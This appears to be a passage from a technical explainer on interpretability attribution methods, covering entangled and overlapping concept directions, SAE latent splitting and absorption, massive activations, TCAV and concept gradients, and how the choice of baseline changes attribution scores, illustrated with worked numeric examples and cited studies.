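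Suppose an analyst wants a direction for "kidney failure" in a model that reads discharge notes. The analyst averages the hidden states of notes that mention kidney failure, does the same for notes that don't, and takes the difference. But patients with kidney failure often receive dialysis. Let $x$ and $y$ be the vectors that the model adds to the hidden state for kidney failure and dialysis, and suppose that dialysis appears in 90% of the notes with kidney failure and in 10% of the others. If everything else averages out, the learned direction is

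$$v = x + (0.9 - 0.1)\,y = x + 0.8\,y$$

If the prediction depends on dialysis alone, with a slope of 1 along $y$ and 0 along $x$, the slope for "kidney failure" should be 0, but $g \cdot v$ is 0.8. The gradient itself is correct, and more notes of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.8 more precise. Choosing the notes so that dialysis is equally common in both groups would remove the error, but the analyst would have to think of dialysis beforehand.

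In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in image classifiers trained on celebrity photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar directions, while attributes that rarely do, such as "mustache" and "makeup", had opposed ones.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such directions entangled. They define a concept's direction as entangled with a second concept if every example containing the second concept projects further onto that direction than every example without it. They re-examined a published use of concept directions in skin cancer diagnosis and found that entanglement made the explanations uninterpretable. The choice of examples *without* the concept also changed what a direction meant, often substantially. The formula above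 shows why, since the 10% matters as much as the 90%. Nicolson and colleagues recommend checking whether related concepts depend on each other as expected before trusting any score built on them.

### Directions that overlap

Directions can also overlap because the model stores its concepts that way. GPT-2's hidden state has 768 dimensions, and one public SAE for it has 24,576 latents. At most 768 directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, so most of the latents must overlap with others.

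Suppose two directions have length 1, $A = (1, 0)$ and $B = (0.8, 0.6)$. Only $B$ is active, at strength 2, so the hidden state is $(1.6, 1.2)$. The target output is the first coordinate, 1.6. Its gradient is $(1, 0)$, so its slope is 1 along $A$ and 0.8 along $B$.

A sparse code such as an SAE's, if it works as intended, gives activations of 0 and 2. The scores are 0 and 1.6, which add up to the output. The other common way to get an activation is to project the hidden state onto each direction. This gives 1.6 for $A$ and 2 for $B$, so the scores are 1.6 and 1.6. They add up to 3.2 because they count the same logit twice. For directions of length 1, and leaving out the remainder, the projection is

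$$h \cdot v_i = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Every active concept therefore adds to the measured activation of its neighbours, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them.

Ablating one concept at a time doesn't reveal the double count. Subtracting $1.6A$ from the hidden state lowers the output by 1.6, and so does subtracting $2B$, so both scores look correct. The error shows only when the hidden state's entire component in the span of $A$ and $B$ is removed, which lowers the output by 1.6, not by 3.2, the sum of the two scores.

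Projection fails because it uses the same vector for writing and for reading. Measuring $A$ while ignoring $B$ requires reading with the vector $(1, -4/3)$, whose dot product with the hidden state is 0. A linear classifier trained to detect a concept learns a reading vector, and its weights can differ considerably from the direction the model writes, which the score needs for its slope. Erogullari and colleagues avoid classifier weights for the related reason that the weights pick up noise and unrelated features. They instead fit the activations as a function of the concept labels.

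When there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all have clean reading vectors, so the active concepts must be determined another way. An SAE uses sparsity. If the dictionary also contains $C = (0, 1)$, the hidden state equals both $2B$ and $1.6A + 1.2C$ exactly. Sparsity favors $2B$ because it needs one latent instead of two. This choice relies on an assumption about how models store concepts, which is reasonable but could be wrong.

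One remedy is to make the directions perpendicular. Erogullari and colleagues add a penalty to the training of the directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{directions}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $C$ is a concept direction, so the penalty grows as the directions overlap more. On two datasets and two image classifiers, the directions became almost or completely perpendicular within 300 passes over the data, and they separated images with a concept from images without it nearly as well as before. A very large weight $\alpha$ would produce perpendicular directions that no longer match any concept. A variant lets the user penalize overlap between chosen pairs more heavily.

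Making concept directions perpendicular is often useful for steering, because a perpendicular "necktie" direction can add a necktie to a face without adding a mustache. But it can make attribution worse. The table applies this method to the example above.

| How the activations are measured | Score of A | Score of B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Projection on A and B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
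| Projection, after turning B until it is perpendicular to A | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Projection, after turning A until it is perpendicular to B | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Projection, after turning both by the same angle | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

All three perpendicular pairs restore completeness, but each divides the credit differently. Only one matches what the model did, and choosing it requires already knowing that $B$ was the active concept.

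### Split and absorbed concepts

A large SAE often uses several narrow latents where a small one uses a single broad latent. Suppose "France" contributes 3.0 to a logit in the small SAE, and the large SAE splits this equally among "French cities", "French food" and "French politics". Each scores 1.0 and ranks below "capital city", which scores 2.0. The scores are correct, but a reader of the ranking would conclude that France hardly mattered. Adding the signed scores of latents with related labels within one layer recovers the 3.0.

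Absorption is harder to notice. SAE training favours few active latents, and a text about Paris is nearly always a text about France. The SAE can therefore represent both concepts with a single active "Paris" latent whose direction includes part of the "France" direction. The "France" latent is then inactive on texts about Paris and scores 0, while the "Paris" score includes the contributions of both concepts.

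The overlap example also applies to absorption. Let $A$ be "France" and let $B$ be the "Paris" latent that has absorbed it. The sparse code still gives "France" a score of 0 and the projection still gives it 1.6, but now the 0 is misleading and the 1.6 is better, because the model did put France into the hidden state. Neither the geometry nor an ablation can distinguish the two cases, so one has to check when the latents are active. If the "France" latent is active on most texts about France but inactive around a few particular words, absorption is a likely reason.

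### When one direction dominates the hidden state

An SAE can also split up something that isn't a concept in the ordinary sense. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. These values create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their meaning. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured how massive activations affect the variance of activations in ten models. In the middle layers, the first principal component alone accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance.

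They prove that infinitely many SAEs can reproduce such a component without error. A simple case needs only two latents. Let $p$ be the dominant direction and $q$ any direction perpendicular to it, and let the latents have the directions

$$d_+ = 0.5\,p + 0.87\,q, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,p - 0.87\,q$$

With an activation of 10 each, the two latents add up to $10p$, because the $q$ parts cancel. If the target output depends only on the $q$ direction, the latents score 8.7 and −8.7, and ablating either one shifts the output by 8.7. But the hidden state contains nothing along $q$, so both scores come from the dictionary rather than the model. Training the SAE from a different random start may result in a different $q$.

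Delisle and Tan observed roughly this. They trained several SAEs on the same data, ranked the latents by how much ablating each one increased the model's prediction error, and counted a latent as reproduced if another run contained one with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. In five models with a strongly dominant component, 43 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, whereas only 19 to 27 would be expected among 50 latents picked at random. In four models, they also removed only the part of each top latent that lies outside the dominant direction, leaving the reconstruction of that direction intact. This did 88 to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latent, as one would expect if the damage comes from breaking a cancellation.

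Rankings by gradient times activation have the same problem. The table gives the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run, before and after the fix that Delisle and Tan propose.

| Model | Ablation ranking | Gradient ranking | Gradient ranking after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 12.5% | 83.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6% | 6% | 89.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92% | 16% | 46.5% |

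Gemma-2-9B's gradient ranking is unstable even after the repair, although its ablation ranking is stable and its dominant component is the weakest of the ten. Something other than massive activations must be disturbing its gradient scores.

The repair, called bypass, subtracts the dominant component from the activations before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction. If retraining isn't possible, the ranking can exclude every latent whose squared cosine with the dominant direction is 0.01 or more. This dropped 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents and raised the recurrence of the top 50 latents by ablation to between 77.5 and 96%. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token of each text alone cuts the component's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. The share also depends on the layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, the component accounts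 for only 11% of the variance, and the top latents recur without any repair.

A selection that ignores the component can also pick latents that are useless for control. Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and patched them to try to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are". This never worked with the original ranking. With the filtered ranking, it worked in only 9.0% of cases on GPT-2, 31.9% on Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

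Massive activations also make the remainder $r$ look smaller than it is. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Judging an SAE by its reconstruction error therefore requires also computing the error without that direction. Some published SAEs avoid most of the problem because their developers normalised the activations or removed extreme ones before training.

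### Named concepts that carry extra information

A concept bottleneck's variables can carry information unrelated to their concepts, even though the labels come first. As Madsen and colleagues explain in their background to Steerling-8B, training usually combines a term that rewards concept activations that match the labels with a term that rewards correct outputs. The second term favours any useful information in a concept's variable, whether or not it belongs to the concept.

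Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.9 in articles about men's sport and 0.7 in articles about women's sport. The target output is the logit of "his" minus the logit of "her", and its slope with respect to "sports" is 5, so the scores are 4.5 and 3.5. The difference of 1 reflects gender, but it is attributed to "sports". The scores are exact, and ablation would confirm them. Rounding the activation to 0 or 1 would remove this information about gender, but it would also discard real differences in how strongly the concept is present.

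Unlabelled concepts, like the discovered ones in Steerling-8B, can hold the extra information instead of the named concepts. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier design for generative models that also penalises any overlap between the unlabelled directions and the named ones. Even with this penalty, the named concepts can still hold the extra information, because the penalty acts on the directions, and in the "sports" example the gender information is in the activation.

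In the extreme case, a bottleneck can work well with meaningless labels. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study bottlenecks added to an already trained image classifier. Developers learn a projection from the classifier's activations to named concepts, then train a new classifier on the projection's output. The researchers show that under certain assumptions a random projection works as well as a learned one. If the activations lie in a subspace of $m$ dimensions, $m$ values from a random projection are enough to reconstruct them, so the new classifier can learn to undo the projection and apply the original classifier's weights.

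A two-dimensional example shows how this affects the scores. Let the activations be $z = (3, 1)$ and the output be $z_1 = 3$. Call $c_1 = z_1 + z_2 = 4$ "yellow belly" and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2 = 2$ "black crown". The output equals $\tfrac{1}{2}c_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}c_2$, so "yellow belly" scores 2 and "black crown" scores 1. The scores sum exactly to the output even though the names are arbitrary. Good accuracy on the task is therefore no evidence that the concepts match their labels, which is also why random dictionaries are useful as a control.

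Schmalwasser and colleagues also trace unfaithful concepts to two problems with the data used to learn them. The first is a mismatch between these images and the images of the task. They suggest training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The more easily it does so, the less one should trust the concepts. The second is automatic labelling. Random mistakes tend to cancel out, but if the labeller always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the projection learns a mixture of the two.

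Large language models depend on automatic labels even more. The 33,000 known concepts of Steerling-8B come from a pipeline called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues extract tags from millions of documents, merge them into a fixed list and train an annotator to apply the list to over a trillion tokens of text. The annotator labels chunks of text rather than individual tokens, so when two concepts usually appear in the same chunk, the model has few examples from which to learn the difference, as with kidney failure and dialysis.

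### Why correlation does not identify an effect

Many researchers rank SAE latents by how closely their activations correlate with some behaviour across many prompts, then ablate or steer the top ones. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared this practice with gradient scores. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a statistical selection method ranked first changed this to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but their theory explains why such cases arise.

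Write $H$ for the hidden states, $F(H)$ for the target output and $\Delta(H)$ for the change that an intervention makes. The quantity of interest is the average first-order effect,

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)]$$

For ablation to zero, this is the gradient-times-input score with a baseline of zero, averaged over prompts and with its sign reversed.

Suppose that a hidden state has two coordinates that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and that the output is the second one, $F(x) = x_2$. Raising only the first coordinate doesn't change the output, because $F$ doesn't depend on it. The gradient, $(0, 1)$, shows this correctly. But the first coordinate correlates perfectly with the output, so a regression line wrongly predicts that raising it by 1 raises the output by 1.

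The general proof extends this idea. Ordinary prompts reveal how $F$ behaves only along the directions in which hidden states differ from one prompt to another. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to all those differences, pick one observed hidden state $x_1$ and define

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

The added term is zero on every observed hidden state, so $F_\zeta$ and $F$ produce identical data, with the same correlations, significance tests and regression coefficients. But their slopes differ by $\zeta$, so the data don't determine the size or sign of the effect of an intervention that moves the hidden state in a direction outside the span of the observed differences.

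In the experiments, the median share of a steering edit that lay outside the observed differences was above 99.9%. But Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length, so the differences could span at most ten of many thousands of dimensions. The share would presumably fall with far more prompts. Anyone with the model's weights can avoid the problem by computing the gradient.

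To see where a correlation goes wrong, Guo and colleagues use a linear probe, a regression of the output on the latent's activation. Multiplying its coefficient by the average size of the edit gives a predicted change $\rho$. The gap between the two predictions splits exactly into three terms:

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual $s$ is nonzero when the output is curved, so that the slope across prompts differs from the model's slope at each prompt. The omitted-variable term $c$ appears when something else in the hidden state varies with the latent, as in the $(X, X)$ example. The edit-gradient covariance $e$ appears when the edit is larger on prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. This is common in ablation, because a rarely active latent gets a large edit on a few prompts and none on the rest. Each row of the table isolates one term, and the last column gives the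 true average effect, calculated from the formulas.

| Hidden state | Output | Edit | Probe $\rho$ | Gradient $\alpha$ | Source of the gap | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | $s = -2$ | 4 |
| $(X, X)$ | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | $c = 1$ | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | $e = -0.5$ | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is exactly right and the gradient is off by a factor of two. The decomposition explains why they disagree, but determining which is closer to the truth requires real interventions.

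Guo and colleagues ran them on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with an SAE at one layer. The eleven tasks included capitals, languages, birthplaces, antonyms, last letters, pattern completion and arithmetic. The target output was the log-probability of the answer. They used 7,063 prompts to select latents and another 1,755 to test them.

The probe's coefficients were much larger than the latents' measured effects. Among the latents selected by the statistical method, the median attribution was 2.8 to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient. When Guo and colleagues instead picked the latents with the largest coefficients, those coefficients were about 130 to 400 times the effect of steering by a small step. The gradient matched small-step steering almost perfectly, with the right sign in all 380 cases. This match mostly confirms that the code is correct, because a gradient measures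 the effect of a tiny step.

Ablation is a harder test. Among ablations that changed the output at all, the results were as follows.

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation of gradient score and true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The 17% rate is below chance partly because the probe reads only the final token. It therefore predicts no change for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt, and Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as a disagreement. Probes that average over all tokens almost entirely avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient score for 16 to 54% of latents, depending on the model and the probe. The correlations in the last column show that on the two Gemma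 models the gradient predicts the direction of an effect much better than its size.

The gradient score can badly misestimate the size of an effect when steering is strong. When Guo and colleagues steered by as much as a latent's largest observed activation, the score had the right sign in at least 93% of cases. At five times that distance, it missed the effect by more than half its own size for 65 to 74% of the statistically selected latents and for 39 to 60% of those with the largest coefficients. Someone who plans to steer that hard needs to run the intervention to measure its effect.

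The two methods also select different latents. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating up to ten latents together had a larger effect on new prompts when they were chosen by gradient than when they were chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficient. The advantage over the statistical method was less certain. Gradient selection had the larger effect in 23 of the 28 combinations, and the interval for the difference included zero.

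None of this corrects a wrong label. If both coordinates in the $(X, X)$ example represent France, perhaps because the SAE has split the concept, then a score of 0 for the first is correct for that latent but wrong for France as a whole. The same can happen when a model computes something redundantly.

### TCAV, Concept Gradients and causal concept effects

Researchers have tried several ways to measure the influence of a human concept, as opposed to a latent, and each handles correlated concepts differently.

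Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, is the best known. Despite its name, a concept activation vector is a concept direction, usually one perpendicular to the boundary that a linear classifier draws between examples with and without the concept. The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs of a class on which the slope along this direction is positive:

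$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : g(x) \cdot v > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Here $X_k$ is the set of inputs of class $k$. The score uses only the gradient, so it also counts inputs that don't contain the concept, and a slope of 0.001 counts as much as a slope of 10. A statistical test against random directions guards against meaningless directions, but it doesn't detect a direction that mixes two concepts. The "kidney failure" direction from the discharge notes has a slope of 0.8 on every note, so its TCAV score is 1, the maximum, even though the model doesn't use kidney failure. TCAV works if the concept is a linear direction in the chosen layer and the label describes that direction completely.

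*Concept Gradient* drops the requirement of a straight direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, represent a concept by any differentiable function $c(h)$ of the hidden state, in practice a copy of the model that they retrain to predict the concept. The slope of the output with respect to the concept is then

$$\frac{\nabla c \cdot \nabla F}{\lVert \nabla c \rVert^2}$$

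Infinitely many changes to the hidden state would raise the concept by a given amount. For example, one can change an object's colour alone, or both its colour and its shape. Bai and colleagues base their formula on the smallest change, which runs along $\nabla c$. For a straight concept direction, the result has the same sign as the slope in TCAV and differs only in scale. The scale can matter when comparing concepts. In one of their examples, TCAV's normalisation makes a concept with a true slope of 0.1 look ten times as influential as one with a slope of 1. The scale cancels out in a gradient-times-input score, as long as the activation and the slope are in the same units.

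The smallest change is defined geometrically and may not be the change a person has in mind. If the retrained copy recognises kidney failure by the mention of dialysis, $\nabla c$ points towards dialysis and the old error returns. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the concept model and the original may rely on different information. They recommend using the latest layer that still predicts the concept well, where less redundant information is left.

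Their method can also score several correlated concepts jointly, so that each slope measures the effect of changing one concept while the others stay fixed. Take the output $y = x_0 + x_1$ with the concepts $c_0 = x_0$ and $c_1 = x_0 + 0.1\,x_1$. Scored separately, the concepts have slopes of 1 and about 1.09. Scored jointly, they have slopes of −9 and 10, because $y = -9c_0 + 10c_1$. The −9 is correct because raising $c_0$ by 1 with $c_1$ fixed requires lowering $x_1$ by 10, so $y$ falls by 9. But hardly anyone who asks whether $c_0$ matters is thinking of that change. On real images, Bai and colleagues found that separate scores agreed better with the attributes that people had labelled. This is evidence that separate scores are readable more than that they are accurate, since a model need not use the attributes that people would.

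A causal concept effect avoids directions altogether and changes the concept in the input. It is the difference

$$\mathbb{E}[m \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}[m \mid do(C = 0)]$$

where $m$ is the target output and $do(C = 1)$ means that someone makes the concept present, as opposed to selecting texts in which it already is. For a discharge note, one would write two versions that differ only in the concept, run the model on both and average the difference over many notes. The pairs break the correlation by construction. They also show only how much the concept matters, not which part of the model responds to it, and they are expensive to write. The method assumes that an editor can change one concept and leave everything else as it was.

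With kidney failure and dialysis, that assumption involves a choice about whether the editor also changes the dialysis. If the editor removes kidney failure from a note but leaves the dialysis in, the model's prediction doesn't change and the effect is 0. But a patient without kidney failure would seldom have been on dialysis. If the editor instead sets dialysis according to the diagnosis, at the rates of 90% and 10%, the effect is 0.8, equal to the slope along the mixed direction. Whether 0.8 is an error therefore depends on whether "the effect of kidney failure" is meant to include its consequences.

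## Choosing the baseline that stands for an absent concept

The analyst has to choose a baseline, which is the activation value that stands for "absent". An editor can remove kidney failure from a discharge note by deleting the sentences about it, but the network's later layers always receive some value for the concept's activation. The choice of baseline determines what the score compares the text with.

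### One text, two comparisons

Suppose a model reads a discharge note, and the target output is the logit of "survives" minus the logit of "dies". Three concepts each have a slope of 1, and the averages come from a large collection of notes.

| Concept | Activation | Average activation | Score against zero | Score against the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medication list | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| full recovery | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
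| follow-up appointment | 0 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

The medication list matters most and the follow-up appointment not at all when the baseline is zero, but the order is reversed when the baseline is the average note. Most notes contain a medication list, so an activation of 5 is only slightly above normal, whereas the missing appointment lowers the output by 4 relative to an average note. Both columns are correct. If the slopes are constant, the output is 7 higher than for a note with none of the three concepts and 1 lower than for an average note.

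With a zero baseline, a concept whose activation is 0 always scores 0, whatever its slope, so its absence can't count for or against an output. In the "Paris" example, "Eiffel Tower" had an activation of 0 and a slope of 4, so it scored 0. If the sentence came from a guidebook in which the concept's activation averages 0.5, and that average were the baseline, the score would be (0 − 0.5) × 4 = −2, and the concept's absence would count as a reason against "Paris".

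Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, give the example of a patient whose blood sugar is 0. Such a level would be fatal, but a zero baseline gives it no importance because the value equals the baseline. For the same reason, a black baseline image gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale.

The baseline also affects how concepts share the credit for an interaction. Sarpong and Commey use the output $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. Against the baseline (0, 0), gradient times input counts the interaction twice, as in the earlier examples. Against (1, 0), the scores are 0 and 1, and their total is right, but the second input gets all the credit because it is the only one that differs from the baseline.

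### Zero, the average or another prompt

There are four main candidates for a baseline.

| Baseline | The score compares the text with | Extra cost | When the state is unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | the same text with the concept switched off | none | the concept is seldom at zero in texts like this one |
| Average | the same text with a typical amount of the concept | one pass over a sample of texts | the concept is usually either off or strong, so the average lies in between |
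| Matched prompt | a second text that differs in a chosen respect | a second prompt and forward pass for each text | the new value doesn't fit the rest of the first text |
| Trained "absent" state | the same text with part of it unknown | special training | rarely for input tokens, but few models have such a state for concepts |

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that setting activations to zero can push a model so far from its normal states that the effects have nothing to do with the role of the part under study. Averages have a similar problem. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, their average is at the centre, where no real activation lies.

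An SAE latent that is active on 1% of tokens, with a strength of 5, has an average activation of 0.05, a value it may never take. Because 0.05 is so close to 0, using the average as the baseline instead of 0 hardly changes the latent's own score when it is active. The choice matters more for latents that are active on most texts. It also matters for totals, because an average baseline gives every inactive latent a small score. Nearly all latents are inactive at any given token, so leaving their scores out of the sum can break completeness.

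Taking the baseline from a matched prompt cancels whatever the two texts share. If one text begins "The teacher" and the other "The teachers", a "school" concept that is equally active in both scores 0, while concepts related to grammatical number stand out. This helps explain why the model wrote "is" rather than "are", but not why it wrote about schools. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer values from another prompt, citing an argument that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it could actually produce. Kramár and colleagues exclude zeros and averages from their definition of an effect for the same reason. But a value from a real prompt can still create an unfamiliar combination, such as a plural activation among activations from a singular sentence.

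A baseline far from the model's usual activations distorts an ablation more directly than it distorts a gradient-times-input score, because only the ablation runs the model at the baseline. The baseline affects the score only through its distance from the actual activation. However, the score grows in proportion to that distance, while its leading error grows with the square. For an activation of 5, using a baseline of 0 instead of 4 makes the score 5 times as large and the leading error 25 times as large.

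Integrated gradients runs the model at points between the input and the baseline. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied it to a language model with a zero baseline and found that large gradients at unfamiliar states close to zero dominated the result. Early tokens got too much credit, which obscured the decisive word, "Columbia".

Some researchers avoid choosing a single baseline by averaging over many texts. For gradient times input this changes nothing, because the score is linear in the baseline:

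$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a_i - a_i^0)\,(g \cdot v_i)\big] = \big(a_i - \mathbb{E}[a_i^0]\big)\,(g \cdot v_i)$$

Averaging the scores over many baselines gives the same result as using the average baseline once, but the corresponding ablations can give different results. Suppose the output is $a^2$ with $a = 3$, and the baseline is 0 or 2, equally often. The score is 12 whether we average the scores or the baselines. Setting $a$ to the average baseline, 1, lowers the output by 8, while setting it to 0 and 2 in separate runs lowers the output by an average of 7.

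### Moving the zero point

A score against zero can depend on how someone happened to encode the data, as Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed. Take a unit in the first layer that computes $w \cdot x + b$. Add a constant vector $m$ to every input and change the bias to $b - w \cdot m$. Then

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

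The unit's value, all later activations, the output and the gradients are unchanged. But gradient times input now multiplies the gradient by $x + m$ instead of $x$, so each input's score changes by its gradient times its component of $m$.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this on a classifier of handwritten digits. One version read pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other read the same images with values from −1 to 0. Both were 98.3% accurate and gave identical outputs, yet gradient times input produced different maps. Integrated gradients gave the same map for both versions when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data, because that value moved along with the images. It failed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, since a single pixel value can't follow a pattern. Using each coordinate's own average avoids this problem, because the shift cancels out:

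$$(x_i + m_i) - (\bar{x}_i + m_i) = x_i - \bar{x}_i$$

The argument applies fully to concept activations computed by projecting a hidden state onto a direction. A projection of zero has no special meaning, and if all hidden states share a large component, every text's projection can be far from zero. Suppose the average projection is 8 for texts with a concept and 6 for texts without it, and the slope is the same for both. With a baseline of zero, an average text without the concept gets three quarters of the score of an average text with it. A better baseline is 6, the average over texts without the concept. The analyst usually has such texts already, because they were needed to find the direction.

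Zero is a less arbitrary baseline for an SAE latent, because the encoder sets the activation to zero whenever the latent's signal falls below a learned threshold, and at zero the latent adds nothing to the reconstruction. Adding 4 to all its activations would make the latent active on nearly every token, which the training penalises or rules out.

SAEs commonly add a constant vector to every reconstruction, and this vector can absorb whatever the training texts have in common. If "English prose" has a strength of about 5 in all of them, the SAE can store that amount in the constant vector and use a latent only for any amount above it. A latent value of zero may therefore mean that a rare concept is absent, but that a common one is present at its usual strength.

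### How much the rankings change

Sturmfels and colleagues compared several baselines for integrated gradients on Inception V4, an image classifier, and did not name a best one. They ranked the pixels of 1,000 images by attribution score, removed the highest-ranked ones and measured how fast the model's score for the correct class fell. Baselines drawn from training images or uniform noise beat most of the others, but a blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. When the test removed a box around the centre of the highlighted region, all the baselines did about the same, and only slightly better than random scores.

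Later work on language models also found that a baseline does well when the test uses the same kind of replacement. *MIB* (2025), which introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, scored the connections in several models by attribution patching with different baselines. It then kept the highest-scoring connections and replaced all the others with values from a matched prompt. The error in the first three rows is the gap between the reduced model's behaviour and the full model's, averaged over many sizes of the reduced model.

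| Test | Average | Matched prompt | Optimised constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name (error) | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen-2.5, choosing the right name (error) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5, multiple choice (error) | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Small model with a known circuit (accuracy, higher is better) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The matched prompt beat the average in all 11 combinations of large model and task. *MIB* attributes this partly to the similarity between the baseline and the test. The last row avoids this bias because it measures how well the scores pick out connections that researchers had built into the model. The matched prompt came last there, though by a small margin.

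Zeros were the worst baseline in *InterpBench* (2024), a collection of small models with known circuits. Replacing parts outside the circuit with averages or with values from other inputs had little or no effect, but replacing them with zeros had significant effects. An analyst using zeros would therefore have credited parts that play no role in the task. This comparison isn't neutral either, because the models were trained with values swapped in from other inputs, which prepared them for that kind of replacement.

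The choice of baseline can also change which attribution method looks best. When Arora and colleagues repeated their benchmark using zeros instead of values from another prompt, gradient methods that had done well before did much worse.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the selected connections change with the baseline. The table compares circuits they found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct using the same gradient method with different baselines. "Average by position" means a separate average for each place in the prompt. The overlap is the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit. The shared counts are calculated from the circuit sizes and overlaps they report.

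| Task | Baselines compared | Connections | Shared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a later year | average, matched prompt | 28, 16 | 16 | 0.57 |
| Choosing a later year | average, average by position | 28, 33 | 14 | 0.30 |
| Choosing the right name | average by position, average | 6, 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Choosing the right name | average by position, matched prompt | 6, 7 | 2 | 0.18 |
| Matching verb to subject | matched prompt, average | 25, 24 | 24 | 0.96 |
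| Matching verb to subject | matched prompt, average by position | 25, 22 | 21 | 0.81 |

Changing the baseline barely alters the circuit for verbs but changes most of the circuit for names. Some of these differences are no larger than sampling noise. When Méloux and colleagues kept the baseline fixed and resampled only the prompts, the average overlap between circuits across their models and tasks was 0.56, about the same as the 0.57 in the first row. The name circuits also matched the full model poorly whichever baseline was used, giving a different answer on 69 to 82% of examples.

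Some broader conclusions don't depend on the baseline. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and found that ablating another task's circuit hurt a task about as much as ablating its own. The paper's conclusions held whether the ablations used zeros or averages. A ranking of individual concepts is more likely to change with the baseline, because a small change in the scores can reverse the order.

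### Baselines that come from training

A diffusion language model such as Steerling-8B has a baseline for missing words that it learned in training. Its training masks each token with a probability that ranges from 0 (the text is intact) to 1 (every token is masked). Madsen and colleagues use this to score an input token by masking it:

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(\mathbf{x}) - \ell_y(\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i})$$

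Here $\ell_y$ is the logit of the output token and $\mathbf{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the text with token $i$ masked. They argue that the comparison is valid only if training covered the altered text. Otherwise, the change in the logit may only show how the model behaves on inputs it was not trained on. Ordinary next-token training includes no masked texts, so zeros, random tokens and improvised masks do not meet this requirement.

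When a baseline uses mask tokens, the amount of masking matters too. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes four baselines for RoBERTa, an older model that learned to fill in masked words: zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the average embedding. The mask baseline replaces every word in the text. Fully masked texts are unfamiliar to RoBERTa, because its training masked only about 15% of the tokens, but diffusion training includes them. Integrated gradients also runs the model on embeddings partway between a word and the mask, which neither kind of training covers.

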